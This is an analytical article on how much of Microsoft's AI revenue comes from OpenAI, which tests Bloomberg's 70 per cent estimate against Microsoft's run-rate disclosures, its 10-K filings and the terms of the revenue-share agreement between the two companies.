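# How Much of Microsoft's AI Business Depends on OpenAI: The 70 Per Cent Estimate

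## What was reported in August 2026

Microsoft's annual report recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from the AI company OpenAI in the twelve months to June 2026. In August 2026 the news agency Bloomberg estimated that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales for the year. Microsoft does not publish its AI sales for a full year, so Bloomberg had to estimate them, at roughly $34 billion, and the 70% figure is no more reliable than that estimate.

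Microsoft sells Windows, the Office programs, the Xbox and many other products. Its cloud computing service, Azure, rents out computing power, storage and access to AI models to other organisations. OpenAI develops AI models and sells access to them, both directly to businesses and through its chatbot, ChatGPT. It had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and took in $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. Training and running its models takes enormous amounts of computing, and OpenAI rents much of it from Azure. On the July 2026 results call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the whole company's revenue for the year above $331 billion, so OpenAI accounted for about 7% of it.

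### From the filing to the headlines

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, so fiscal 2026 ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Microsoft published its 10-K for the year on 29 July 2026, together with its fourth-quarter results. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $90 billion, above Wall Street's expectations.

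The OpenAI figure was harder to find. It is in Note 1 to the financial statements, on accounting policies, on page 60 of Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). In one paragraph there, Microsoft reports $24.1 billion in revenue from "commercial arrangements with OpenAI", including revenue-share payments, which are a percentage of OpenAI's own sales. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills on 30 June. The paragraph gives no figure for fiscal 2025, so it doesn't show how fast the revenue grew.

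Bloomberg published its analysis a week later, on Wednesday 5 August. *微软的最新披露显示其人工智能销售主要来自OpenAI* (2026), a news flash on the Chinese financial portal East Money (东方财富网), is time-stamped 02:08 on 6 August in Beijing, which was early afternoon on 5 August in New York. Another Chinese flash, 华尔街见闻's *微软的AI销售主要源自OpenAI，凸显对紧密合作伙伴的依赖程度*, reported that Microsoft's shares extended their fall that day to 1.5% as the report came out. The reaction was modest, though the $24.1 billion figure had already been public for a week.

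Bloomberg put OpenAI's share of the year's AI revenue at "more than half, and likely about 70%", in a passage that the technology writer Ed Zitron reproduces in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. "More than half" is the safer claim, since it holds for any AI total below $48.2 billion. Other accounts were less careful. Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances, turned the estimate into "70% or more" in his own summary. The market service Newsquawk attributed the finding to Microsoft in its headline, *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. The East Money flash gave the 70% without saying it was an estimate, and made the $24.1 billion sound like OpenAI's income.

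In the headline of *Microsoft filings suggest "around 70%" of its AI revenue...*, Windows Central, a site that covers Microsoft's products, described the 70% as "concentrated entirely on OpenAI" and called this rather unhealthy. "Entirely" applies only to the 70%, but a hurried reader could think that all of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on OpenAI, which nobody had estimated. The article also treats the whole sum as payment for computing, although Microsoft's figure includes the revenue share, and it puts OpenAI's annual revenue at $2-5 billion, far below the $13.1 billion that OpenAI reported for 2025.

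*Microsoft's AI business is booming*, in The Next Web, handled the number better by calling it "an estimate, not a hard number" and explaining where the total came from.

### Run rates and misplaced dates

Bloomberg needed a starting figure for Microsoft's AI sales, and Microsoft had given one only twice. Microsoft reports its revenue in three segments, none of which is AI. Both figures were run rates rather than revenue, and they were for what Microsoft calls its "AI business", a term it has not publicly defined in full.

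A run rate is the revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. If a business sells $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion in four successive quarters, its revenue for the year is $10 billion, but its run rate at the end is $16 billion, four times the last quarter's revenue. The faster a business grows, the more its latest run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. With its results for the quarter to March, Microsoft (2026) announced that its AI business had passed a run rate of $37 billion, up 123% on the year before. Microsoft had not earned that much from AI in the preceding twelve months, so dividing $24.1 billion by $37 billion would compare a full year's revenue with a figure scaled up from a shorter period.

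Microsoft reported the earlier AI run rate, above $13 billion, on its January 2025 results call, whose transcript Fortune (2025) published. Fortune's summary labels the quarter "Q2 2025", which is easy to misread because it refers to Microsoft's fiscal year. The quarter ended in December 2024, since fiscal 2025 had begun that July.

| When Microsoft published it | Period covered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
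| January 2025 | Quarter to December 2024 | AI run rate above $13 billion |
| April 2026 | Quarter to March 2026 | AI run rate above $37 billion |
| 29 July 2026 | Year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 | $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI |

Several reports of Bloomberg's analysis got these dates wrong. The fullest Chinese account (杨, in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*) first gives the fiscal year correctly, but later says it ended in June 2025. It also dates the $37 billion run rate to March 2025, one quarter after the $13 billion, and calls the growth impressive. The $37 billion figure is actually from March 2026, fifteen months after the $13 billion. Microsoft's growth rate rules out the earlier date, since a 123% increase to $37 billion implies a run rate of about $16.6 billion in March 2025.

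Nadella gave the $37 billion figure in April 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* wrongly dates it to late March, before the quarter had closed. The OpenAI figure of $24.1 billion is revenue that Microsoft had already booked in fiscal 2026, which had ended five weeks before Newsquawk wrongly called the figure "forward-looking" and described it as modelled rather than realised revenue. The only modelled number in the story is Bloomberg's total.

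Microsoft gave the OpenAI figure again in its next 10-Q, which is the October entry in the table. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the $10 billion was about 11% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Microsoft made less than that from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

### Why the disclosure was news

Until July 2026, Microsoft disclosed its dealings with OpenAI piecemeal. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025), in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short*, reviewed what was available in November 2025 and found little. Microsoft had first stated the size of its stake, roughly 27%, only on 28 October 2025. That week it also first distinguished the $13 billion it had promised to invest from the $11.6 billion it had paid in. It had mentioned revenue sharing with OpenAI but had not explained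 how the sharing worked.

According to EMARKETER's *Microsoft needs Copilot to scale as Azure growth plateaus*, Microsoft's results for the quarter to December 2025 showed a $625 billion backlog of contracted sales not yet recognised as revenue, about 45% of it from OpenAI's commitments. Investors could see from this how much OpenAI had promised to buy, but not how much it was already buying. On 1 May 2026, om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* described OpenAI's spending on Azure as part of the $37 billion run rate, but Microsoft had still not published a figure for how large a part.

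It is less clear why Microsoft disclosed the figures when it did. The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky, who runs the data firm Nonlinear Analytics and co-wrote the November critique, suggested in a research note that the disclosure might be related to OpenAI's plans to list its shares. Microsoft instead says in the 10-K that it is disclosing the revenue and the unpaid bills in accordance with ASC 850, the US accounting rule on related parties. OpenAI counts as a related party because Microsoft accounts for its stake by the equity method, under which an investor records its share of another company's profits and losses outside its own revenue.

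The rule explains why Microsoft should disclose the figure, but not why it started in July 2026. Microsoft was already using the equity method for OpenAI in its October 2025 10-Q, and it recorded losses on the investment in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Usvyatsky's suggestion does address the timing. *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn*, a reposted article, reports that OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document with which a company registers shares for sale to the public, though it had not decided when to list. Microsoft's 10-K followed seven weeks later. A company going public normally has to describe its dealings with large shareholders, so OpenAI might well have disclosed the figure anyway. But the closeness of the dates is weak evidence, and there is another possible explanation. ASC 850 covers material transactions, and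 the sum may simply have become too large to leave out.

### Investor, supplier, licensee and competitor

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began in 2019, when Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment and OpenAI agreed to develop its products exclusively on Azure (McLaughlin and Holmes, *Free Rent*). Microsoft was therefore both investor and supplier from the start, and people have suspected ever since that Microsoft is paying for its own sales. om.co describes the cash as leaving Microsoft as an investment and returning as cloud revenue.

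Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI can explain only a small part of the revenue it recorded from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. By June 2026 Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI over the whole partnership, about half of that one year's revenue, and only about $0.3 billion of it since the previous September. Most of the money OpenAI spent with Microsoft that year must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

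Microsoft also licenses OpenAI's models, under rights that now run to 2032, and builds them into its own products, such as the Copilot assistants in Office. For three years it was the only cloud provider that could sell OpenAI's models to other businesses, but businesses bought more access directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology*. The two companies also compete in finished applications, where Microsoft is the second-largest seller, behind OpenAI (Holmes, in *Microsoft Reveals It's the No. 2 Seller of AI Apps Behind OpenAI*).

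Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the accompanying agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs. The Polish site CentrumXP noted in its coverage of the 10-K that an April 2026 amendment let OpenAI work with Amazon's cloud. It also gave Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as 27%, the figure from the previous autumn, but new funding had diluted the stake to about 25% by June 2026.

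Microsoft took a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on it in the June quarter. OpenAI listed its reliance on Microsoft among the risks in a document for investors. A spokesperson called the wording standard legal disclosure.

### Two questions behind one number

Bloomberg's 70% figure concerns how much of Microsoft's AI sales OpenAI pays for, not how much Microsoft's products rely on OpenAI's models. Much of the August coverage did not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

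Suppose a bank buys Copilot for its staff, and Copilot answers their questions with an OpenAI model. The bank's payment counts towards Microsoft's AI total but not towards the $24.1 billion, because the customer is the bank, not OpenAI. When OpenAI trains a new model on Azure, its bill counts towards the $24.1 billion, whether or not any Microsoft product uses the model.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer can therefore change separately from its dependence on OpenAI's models. If Microsoft replaced the OpenAI models in Copilot with its own MAI models, which it says already generate images in Bing and PowerPoint, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue would hardly change. That share would drop sharply if OpenAI moved half its computing to Amazon, but Copilot would work as before.

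The Next Web is careful with the estimate, but it conflates Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's spending with its use of OpenAI's models. It reports a memo in which Jay Parikh, who heads Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot, the company's programming assistant, and it presents this as a smaller sign of the same dependence. But the engineers' use of Sol adds nothing to what OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing. The Next Web then lists the MAI models among Microsoft's attempts to diversify and concludes that the effort "has not moved the number that matters". Changing the model inside a product was never likely to reduce OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business. For that, Microsoft would have to sell more AI to other customers, or OpenAI would have to buy less.

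## Calculating the share and testing it

Microsoft reported the $24.1 billion in accounts that Deloitte & Touche audited, so testing the 70% share means testing Bloomberg's estimate of Microsoft's AI revenue for the year.

Zitron quotes Bloomberg's explanation of its method. Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI run rate kept growing at 123% a year, the rate Microsoft had reported for March. On that assumption, the AI business would have brought in roughly $34 billion in the year to June. Dividing $24.1 billion by $34 billion gives 71%, which rounds to "about 70%". The Next Web describes the same method but rounds the result down to "roughly two thirds". By the end of the article, it attributes the 70% to Microsoft's filing.

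Neither account gives quarterly figures, so the calculation below reconstructs the $34 billion from Microsoft's disclosures. Bloomberg may have calculated its total differently.

### From a run rate to a year's revenue

Microsoft (2026) announced a run rate of $37 billion for the quarter to March 2026. If that figure is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four, revenue for the quarter was $9.25 billion.

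Growth of 123% means that revenue multiplied by 2.23 over four quarters. If it grew by the same percentage each quarter, the quarterly factor is the fourth root of 2.23:

2.23^(1/4) ≈ 1.222

AI revenue therefore grew by about 22% a quarter. Dividing $9.25 billion by 1.222 gives $7.6 billion for the quarter to December 2025, and dividing again gives $6.2 billion for the quarter to September. Multiplying $9.25 billion by 1.222 gives $11.3 billion for the quarter to June 2026. The four quarters total $34.3 billion, and $24.1 billion is 70% of that.

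Only the June quarter falls after the period Microsoft described. The 123% growth rate implies AI revenue of about $4.15 billion in the quarter to March 2025, so the September and December quarters fall between two quarters with known revenue.

Microsoft's earlier disclosure allows a cross-check. A run rate of $13 billion for the quarter to December 2024 means $3.25 billion of revenue in that quarter. Five quarters later, quarterly revenue was $9.25 billion, or 2.85 times as much, which is equivalent to compound growth of 23% a quarter. Repeating the calculation with this growth rate gives $34.2 billion for fiscal 2026, and again a share of 70%. The check is only partly independent, since both calculations start from the $37 billion run rate.

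Growth need not have been a constant percentage, of course. Microsoft adds data centres in lumps, and its AI sales could have risen by roughly equal dollar amounts instead. That makes almost no difference either:

| Quarter to | 123% a year | Growth between the two disclosures | Equal dollar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.2bn | $6.1bn | $6.7bn |
| December 2025 | $7.6bn | $7.5bn | $8.0bn |
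| March 2026 | $9.25bn | $9.25bn | $9.25bn |
| June 2026 | $11.3bn | $11.4bn | $10.5bn |
| Fiscal 2026 | $34.3bn | $34.2bn | $34.4bn |
| OpenAI's share | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The result is so stable because of where the March quarter falls in the fiscal year. If g is the quarterly growth factor, the year's AI revenue in billions of dollars is

9.25 × (1/g² + 1/g + 1 + g)

A higher g makes the June quarter larger but the September and December quarters smaller, and the changes nearly cancel. With growth of 15% a quarter, the share is 69%, and with 30% it is 71%. As long as growth was fairly steady, the 70% estimate therefore depends little on the 123% growth rate and much more on the $37 billion.

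### Changing the assumptions

Larger changes in the share come from a break in growth around June, or from a different meaning of "run rate".

| Assumption | AI revenue, fiscal 2026 | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 22% a quarter throughout | $34.3bn | 70% |
| Growth stopped after March | $32.3bn | 75% |
| The run rate was one month's revenue times twelve | $32.1bn | 75% |
| One month times twelve, and growth stopped after March | $30.8bn | 78% |
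| A flat $37 billion for the year | $37.0bn | 65% |
| The total at which OpenAI's share is exactly half | $48.2bn | 50% |

Microsoft's AI sales probably kept growing after March. On the company's July 2026 results call, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that revenue from Azure and other cloud services had grown 43% in the June quarter, up from 40% in the March quarter. Microsoft had also brought new capacity online earlier than planned and sold it quickly. Some of the cloud growth had nothing to do with AI, but AI sales are unlikely to have stalled while Azure's growth sped up.

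Zitron writes that a run rate means an unspecified month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some companies do calculate it that way, and Microsoft's April announcement doesn't rule it out, because it gave no period for the $37 billion. If March alone brought in a twelfth of that, or $3.1 billion, then January and February brought in less, and the quarter's total was about $8.7 billion instead of $9.25 billion. The estimates for the other quarters fall in proportion, so OpenAI's share rises.

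Zitron also divides OpenAI's revenue by the full $37 billion and gets 64.8%. Dividing $24.1 billion by $37 billion gives 65.1%, so Zitron probably rounded OpenAI's revenue down to $24 billion. But AI revenue would have reached $37 billion for the fiscal year only if the June quarter had brought in $14.0 billion, 51% more than the quarter before.

That isn't impossible. Revenue in Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contained Azure, rose by $4.6 billion between the March and June quarters. If all of that increase had been AI revenue, Microsoft's AI revenue for the June quarter would have been $13.9 billion, and OpenAI's share for the year would have been 65%. But Hood said that customers were increasingly building on both AI and non-AI infrastructure, so AI probably didn't account for all of the increase, which would make OpenAI's share higher. Some growth in AI sales outside the segment,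 mainly from Copilot, would make it lower. As far as growth is concerned, 65% looks like a reasonable low estimate.

A smaller reason to lower the 70% estimate is that Microsoft said its run rate had "surpassed" $37 billion, so the true figure was somewhat higher. It was presumably still below $38 billion, or Microsoft would have given that number instead. A run rate just short of $38 billion would lower the share to a little under 69%.

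Zitron suspects that the share is "far, far more" than 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figures. A share of 80% would put AI revenue for the year at $30.1 billion. In the reconstruction, the first three quarters account for $23.0 billion of that, which leaves $7.1 billion for the June quarter, a fall of 23% in three months. Under the single-month reading, AI revenue would still have had to fall slightly. In the same piece, Zitron mentions another estimate of over 70%, but it covers the combined share of AI revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts Bloomberg's estimate for Microsoft alone.

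Bloomberg's safer claim, "more than half", still holds. It would be false only if AI revenue were above $48.2 billion. AI revenue was $23.0 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have had to reach $25.2 billion in the June quarter, nearly three times as much as in the March quarter. Microsoft's total revenue rose by only $7.1 billion between those quarters, from $82.9 billion to $90.0 billion.

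The claim doesn't depend on how AI sales grew earlier in the year either. Suppose they had been $9.25 billion a quarter from July 2025, which contradicts the growth Microsoft reported. They would still have had to reach $20.5 billion in the June quarter, an increase of over $11 billion. For that to fit within Microsoft's total sales, sales of everything else would have had to fall by about $4 billion in the same three months.

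### What Microsoft counts as AI

All of these calculations assume that OpenAI's $24.1 billion is part of Microsoft's AI business, which Microsoft hasn't confirmed. Microsoft identifies the $24.1 billion by customer but appears to define its AI business by product, so some of what OpenAI buys could fall outside that business.

In the announcement that gave the $37 billion figure, Microsoft mentions its AI business only once, in a remark by Nadella, and does not list what it includes. The best guide to where AI sales are recorded is the 10-K's description of the company's three segments. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for office workers, is in the same segment as Office and LinkedIn. Azure's AI services and GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, are in Intelligent Cloud. The segment with Windows and Xbox also contains search advertising, which includes another product called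 simply Copilot. To calculate an AI total, Microsoft must pick amounts out of all three segments, which outsiders cannot do.

Bundles make the share even harder to calculate. During the June quarter, Microsoft began selling E7, a package that combines Copilot with its E5 office suite, the Entra security products and Agent 365, a tool for managing AI agents. By the end of July, customers had bought millions of E7 seats. They pay a single price, only part of which is for AI. In its 10-K, Microsoft says it divides revenue from certain contracts among its segments according to the relative value of the products, but it gives no such rule for separating AI revenue from the rest.

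OpenAI buys more from Microsoft than GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the work of training and running AI models. Nadella told investors on the July call that OpenAI was among the customers using Cobalt, Microsoft's own general-purpose processors. ChatGPT also uses Web IQ, a Microsoft service that supplies AI agents with information from the web. It is unclear whether ordinary processors count as part of Microsoft's AI business when OpenAI rents them. Nadella argued on the call that such processors matter as much as GPUs for running agents, which suggests a broad view of what counts, but his argument is not an accounting definition.

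The revenue share raises a similar doubt, because Microsoft can collect it without supplying anything extra. Microsoft could reasonably include it in the AI business because the money comes from AI products, and a company that wants to show investors a large AI business has an incentive to include it. Microsoft could also exclude it on the grounds that the AI business consists of what Microsoft itself sells.

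If, for example, $4 billion of OpenAI's payments fell outside the AI business, OpenAI would account for $20.1 billion of the $34.3 billion, or 59%. This is its share of Microsoft's AI business as Microsoft defines it, and it would leave out $4 billion that Microsoft did receive from an AI company for AI-related reasons. Counting everything OpenAI pays as AI revenue would add the $4 billion to both figures, giving $24.1 billion out of $38.3 billion, or 63%.

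"More than half" is therefore a little more vulnerable to problems with the definition of AI revenue than to problems with growth. OpenAI's share of the AI business as Microsoft defines it would drop to half if $6.9 billion of the payments fell outside that definition. That is 29% of everything OpenAI paid and more than half of the $13.1 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025. OpenAI was growing fast in 2026, so the comparison with 2025 makes the estimate look somewhat safer than it is, but $6.9 billion is still a large amount to exclude. If all of OpenAI's payments count as AI revenue, $13.9 billion of AI revenue would have to fall outside Microsoft's definition before the share dropped to half.

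Hood also said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than "frontier model companies", presumably meaning the developers of the most advanced AI models. Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure, the commercial versions of Microsoft 365 and some other services, had revenue of $214.4 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 11.2% of that, leaving 88.8% for everyone else. This fits Hood's statement if the whole $24.1 billion is cloud revenue. But the statement also fits if the revenue share lies outside the cloud total and other AI developers make up the difference, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft counts the revenue share as cloud revenue.

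### Whether $10 billion is enough for everything else

Subtracting $24.1 billion from $34.3 billion leaves $10.2 billion. If the 70% estimate is right, and all of OpenAI's payments count as AI revenue, then $10.2 billion is what Microsoft earned from all its other AI sales in fiscal 2026. If those sales clearly brought in much more, some part of the estimate would have to be wrong.

Copilot is the easiest to check because Microsoft counts its subscriptions. In July, Microsoft announced that it had over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, each for one user, by the end of the fiscal year. That is still the latest count, because in October Microsoft gave no new user numbers for Copilot and talked about revenue and usage instead (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

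Nadella didn't say how much revenue a seat brings in, so any price here is an assumption. At $30 a month, 30 million seats would earn $10.8 billion a year, more than the entire remainder. But this calculation repeats the run-rate mistake by applying the year-end number of seats to all twelve months, so it doesn't disprove the 70% estimate. Microsoft added more than twice as many seats in the June quarter as in the March quarter, and a seat sold in June earned at most one month's revenue before the year closed.

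If Copilot instead had an average of 15 million seats over the year, it would have brought in $5.4 billion at $30 a seat per month, or $3.6 billion at $20. That would leave between $4.8 billion and $6.6 billion for Microsoft's other AI products. The lower price may be more accurate, since many seats go to very large buyers, who can usually negotiate. NHS England, for example, is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats.

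GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in July, but that figure doesn't count paying seats, so it is little help in estimating revenue. Copilot's revenue rose by over 60% in the June quarter, helped by a switch in June to charging for usage. Fiscal 2026 included only the first month of the new pricing.

The remainder also includes Foundry, the Azure service businesses use to build applications on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Foundry had 100,000 customers, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but Microsoft again gave no dollar figure. Smaller products such as Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors, are also part of the remainder, as is whatever computing Microsoft rents to other AI developers.

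Hood's remark about frontier model companies limits how large that last item can be. If "nearly 90%" means at least 88%, those companies together paid no more than about $25.7 billion for cloud services. Subtracting OpenAI's $24.1 billion leaves at most about $1.6 billion for Anthropic and the rest. If it means at least 87%, that limit rises to about $3.8 billion. Both limits assume that all of OpenAI's payments are cloud revenue, and would be higher if some are not.

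If nearly all of the $10.2 billion in AI sales were cloud sales, AI made up about 5% of the $190 billion that customers other than OpenAI spent on Microsoft's cloud. That seems believable for a year in which most of the 30 million Copilot seats were new or not yet sold, although it is low for a company that talks about AI as much as Microsoft does.

The remaining $10.2 billion could cover Microsoft's other AI revenue, with little to spare, but the dollar figures needed to confirm it are missing. If Copilot, GitHub, Foundry and the others had earned $15 billion, about $5 billion of OpenAI's payments would have to fall outside the AI business for Microsoft's run rate to be correct, and OpenAI's share of the AI business would be 56%.

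### The September 2026 quarter

Bishop reported $10 billion of OpenAI revenue for the quarter to September 2026. The quarterly average for fiscal 2026 was $6.0 billion.

Microsoft's AI revenue for the quarter is still missing. The highlights in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release include growth rates for Azure and several other products but no AI run rate. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a detailed summary of the October results call by the market-research firm AlphaSense, doesn't include one either. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft did publish Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, at $33.2 billion. Microsoft also replaced its three segments with two. The larger one, Agents and Infra, had revenue of $76.8 billion, but this is not an AI total because the segment also includes ordinary cloud services and software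 licences.

Without a new AI figure, the only option is to extend the old growth rate by another quarter. Multiplying $11.3 billion by 1.222 gives AI revenue of $13.8 billion, of which OpenAI's $10 billion is 72%.

The increase from 70% to 72% should not be taken as a trend. The AI total now lies two quarters beyond Microsoft's last disclosure, and a modest error in the growth rate would wipe out the difference. The $10 billion is more useful for working out how OpenAI's payments probably developed during fiscal 2026, which Microsoft didn't report quarter by quarter. If they grew by a constant percentage, added up to $24.1 billion over the four quarters and reached $10 billion in the fifth, they grew by about 24% a quarter:

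| Quarter to | AI revenue (reconstructed) | OpenAI revenue (assuming steady growth) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.2bn | $4.2bn | 69% |
| December 2025 | $7.6bn | $5.3bn | 70% |
| March 2026 | $9.25bn | $6.5bn | 70% |
| June 2026 | $11.3bn | $8.1bn | 71% |
| September 2026 | $13.8bn | $10.0bn | 72% |

OpenAI's actual payments were no doubt more uneven. But the March row is useful because its AI revenue comes directly from Microsoft's run rate, with no assumption about what happened later. The only uncertain figure in that row is OpenAI's $6.5 billion, and the share is still about 70%.

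The 72% estimate for the September quarter is more likely too high than too low. The table leaves $3.8 billion for Microsoft's other AI customers, about twice as much as a year earlier, but several of the products they buy were growing faster. Foundry's revenue more than tripled over the year to September, according to AlphaSense, and Foundry had over 120,000 customers. Millward reported that the credits customers spend on GitHub's AI agents had more than doubled. If AI sales to everyone except OpenAI had tripled in a year, they would have come to about $5.8 billion, and OpenAI's share would have been 63%.

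Copilot sales suggest the same. Unless customers cancelled seats over the summer, Microsoft had at least 30 million paid seats throughout the quarter. At an assumed $30 per seat per month, they would have brought in $2.7 billion, leaving only $1.1 billion for GitHub Copilot, Foundry and all other AI sales on Azure. At $20, they would have brought in $1.8 billion, leaving a more plausible $2.0 billion. Either customers pay well under $30 on average, or AI revenue had grown beyond the extrapolated figure.

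OpenAI still seems to have provided most of Microsoft's AI revenue. Its share would have been below half only if the AI business had brought in more than $20 billion in the quarter, over twice as much as in the quarter to March. That would have required an increase of nearly $11 billion in six months, when the whole company's revenue rose by $9.4 billion. On the October call, Millward reported, Nadella dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" and said he did not consider this a business. He seemed to be describing other cloud providers, but Microsoft's own AI business probably relied on OpenAI for between 60% and 75% of its sales that quarter.

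If Microsoft published a new AI run rate, most of this guesswork would be unnecessary. Microsoft has now reported OpenAI revenue for a single quarter, so anyone could calculate the share by multiplying that figure by four and dividing it by the AI run rate for the same quarter. For the quarter to September 2026, a run rate of $55 billion would mean a share of about 72%, and $80 billion would mean half.

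## Separating what OpenAI pays for

The $24.1 billion in the 70% estimate combines several kinds of revenue from OpenAI. The Decoder lists computing power, the costs of developing models, and a share of OpenAI's own revenue. In the 10-K, Microsoft describes the total as "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments" and doesn't split it. A Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed that it covers all sales to OpenAI as well as the revenue share, according to 杨, but analysts still had to guess the proportions. These affect how much the revenue is worth, because Microsoft has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity to earn the computing revenue, while the revenue share costs it almost nothing but has an end date.

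### Running models and building them

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, a model running on chips in a data centre produces the answer. Engineers call this inference, and OpenAI needs more of it as use of its products grows, including use by people who don't pay. Building a new model also takes a great deal of computing, both for the final training run and for the experiments before it.

The best evidence on how OpenAI divides its spending comes from its audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion of expenses with Microsoft in 2025, about half of its total. The Financial Times verified the documents.

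| Type of expense in OpenAI's accounts, 2025 | With Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59bn | $19.18bn |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05bn | $7.5bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53bn | $5.73bn |
| General and administrative | $0.04bn | $1.57bn |
| All expenses | $17.2bn | $34.0bn |

The split between research and development and cost of revenue may not match the split between building models and serving customers. Research and development makes up 62% of Microsoft's bill. Zitron thinks this figure most likely refers to training, but an earlier leak makes that doubtful. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reported that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on Azure inference in the first nine months of 2025, yet everything in the Microsoft column except research comes to only $6.6 billion for the whole year.

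If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2 billion of inference as research. That is possible, since researchers also run models to test them and to generate training data. If inference in the December quarter only matched the September quarter's $3.65 billion, it totalled $12.3 billion for the year, or 72% of what Microsoft charged OpenAI. It is unclear how much of Microsoft's computing revenue depends on ChatGPT's traffic and how much on OpenAI's research budget.

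### The terms of the revenue share

When OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue share would continue "at the same percentage" but didn't give the number. The figure usually cited is 20%. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that the original partnership agreement entitled Microsoft to that share through 2030. During earlier negotiations, OpenAI had told some shareholders that the percentage would drop considerably, but the companies ultimately kept it and capped the total. The cap is reportedly $38 billion, a figure The Information got from one person and Reuters repeated in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026).

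The April amendment also removed a condition about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI as capable as people across most tasks. In October 2025 Microsoft had told investors that the revenue share would continue "until AGI or through 2030", so a breakthrough at OpenAI could have ended the payments early. They now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft gave up unlimited payments but gained more certainty about how long they would last.

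Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI in return. Until April, it paid OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. These payments were fairly small, as OpenAI's audited accounts show that Microsoft paid it $303 million for all purposes in 2025.

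At a 20% revenue share, Microsoft would reach the $38 billion cap after OpenAI had made $190 billion in sales. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies that Microsoft would have received $135 billion without the cap, from $675 billion of OpenAI sales. That is a very ambitious forecast, and if OpenAI sells much less, the cap costs Microsoft much less than $97 billion.

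### Estimating the split

To estimate the revenue share for fiscal 2026, we need OpenAI's revenue from July 2025 to June 2026, which OpenAI hasn't published. Its audited revenue for calendar 2025 was $13.07 billion. The Information reported $4.3 billion for the first half, which leaves about $8.8 billion for July to December.

Estimating OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2026 takes more guesswork. The Deep Dive (2026) reported that monthly revenue had reached nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI would have taken in about $12 billion over the next six months if revenue stayed at that level, or $14.3 billion if it grew by 5% a month. Revenue had roughly doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, and another doubling would give $17.5 billion.

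| OpenAI's revenue, January to June 2026 | OpenAI's revenue, fiscal 2026 | Revenue share at 20% | Computing and other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at $2bn a month | $20.8bn | $4.2bn | $19.9bn (83%) |
| Growing 5% a month | $23.1bn | $4.6bn | $19.5bn (81%) |
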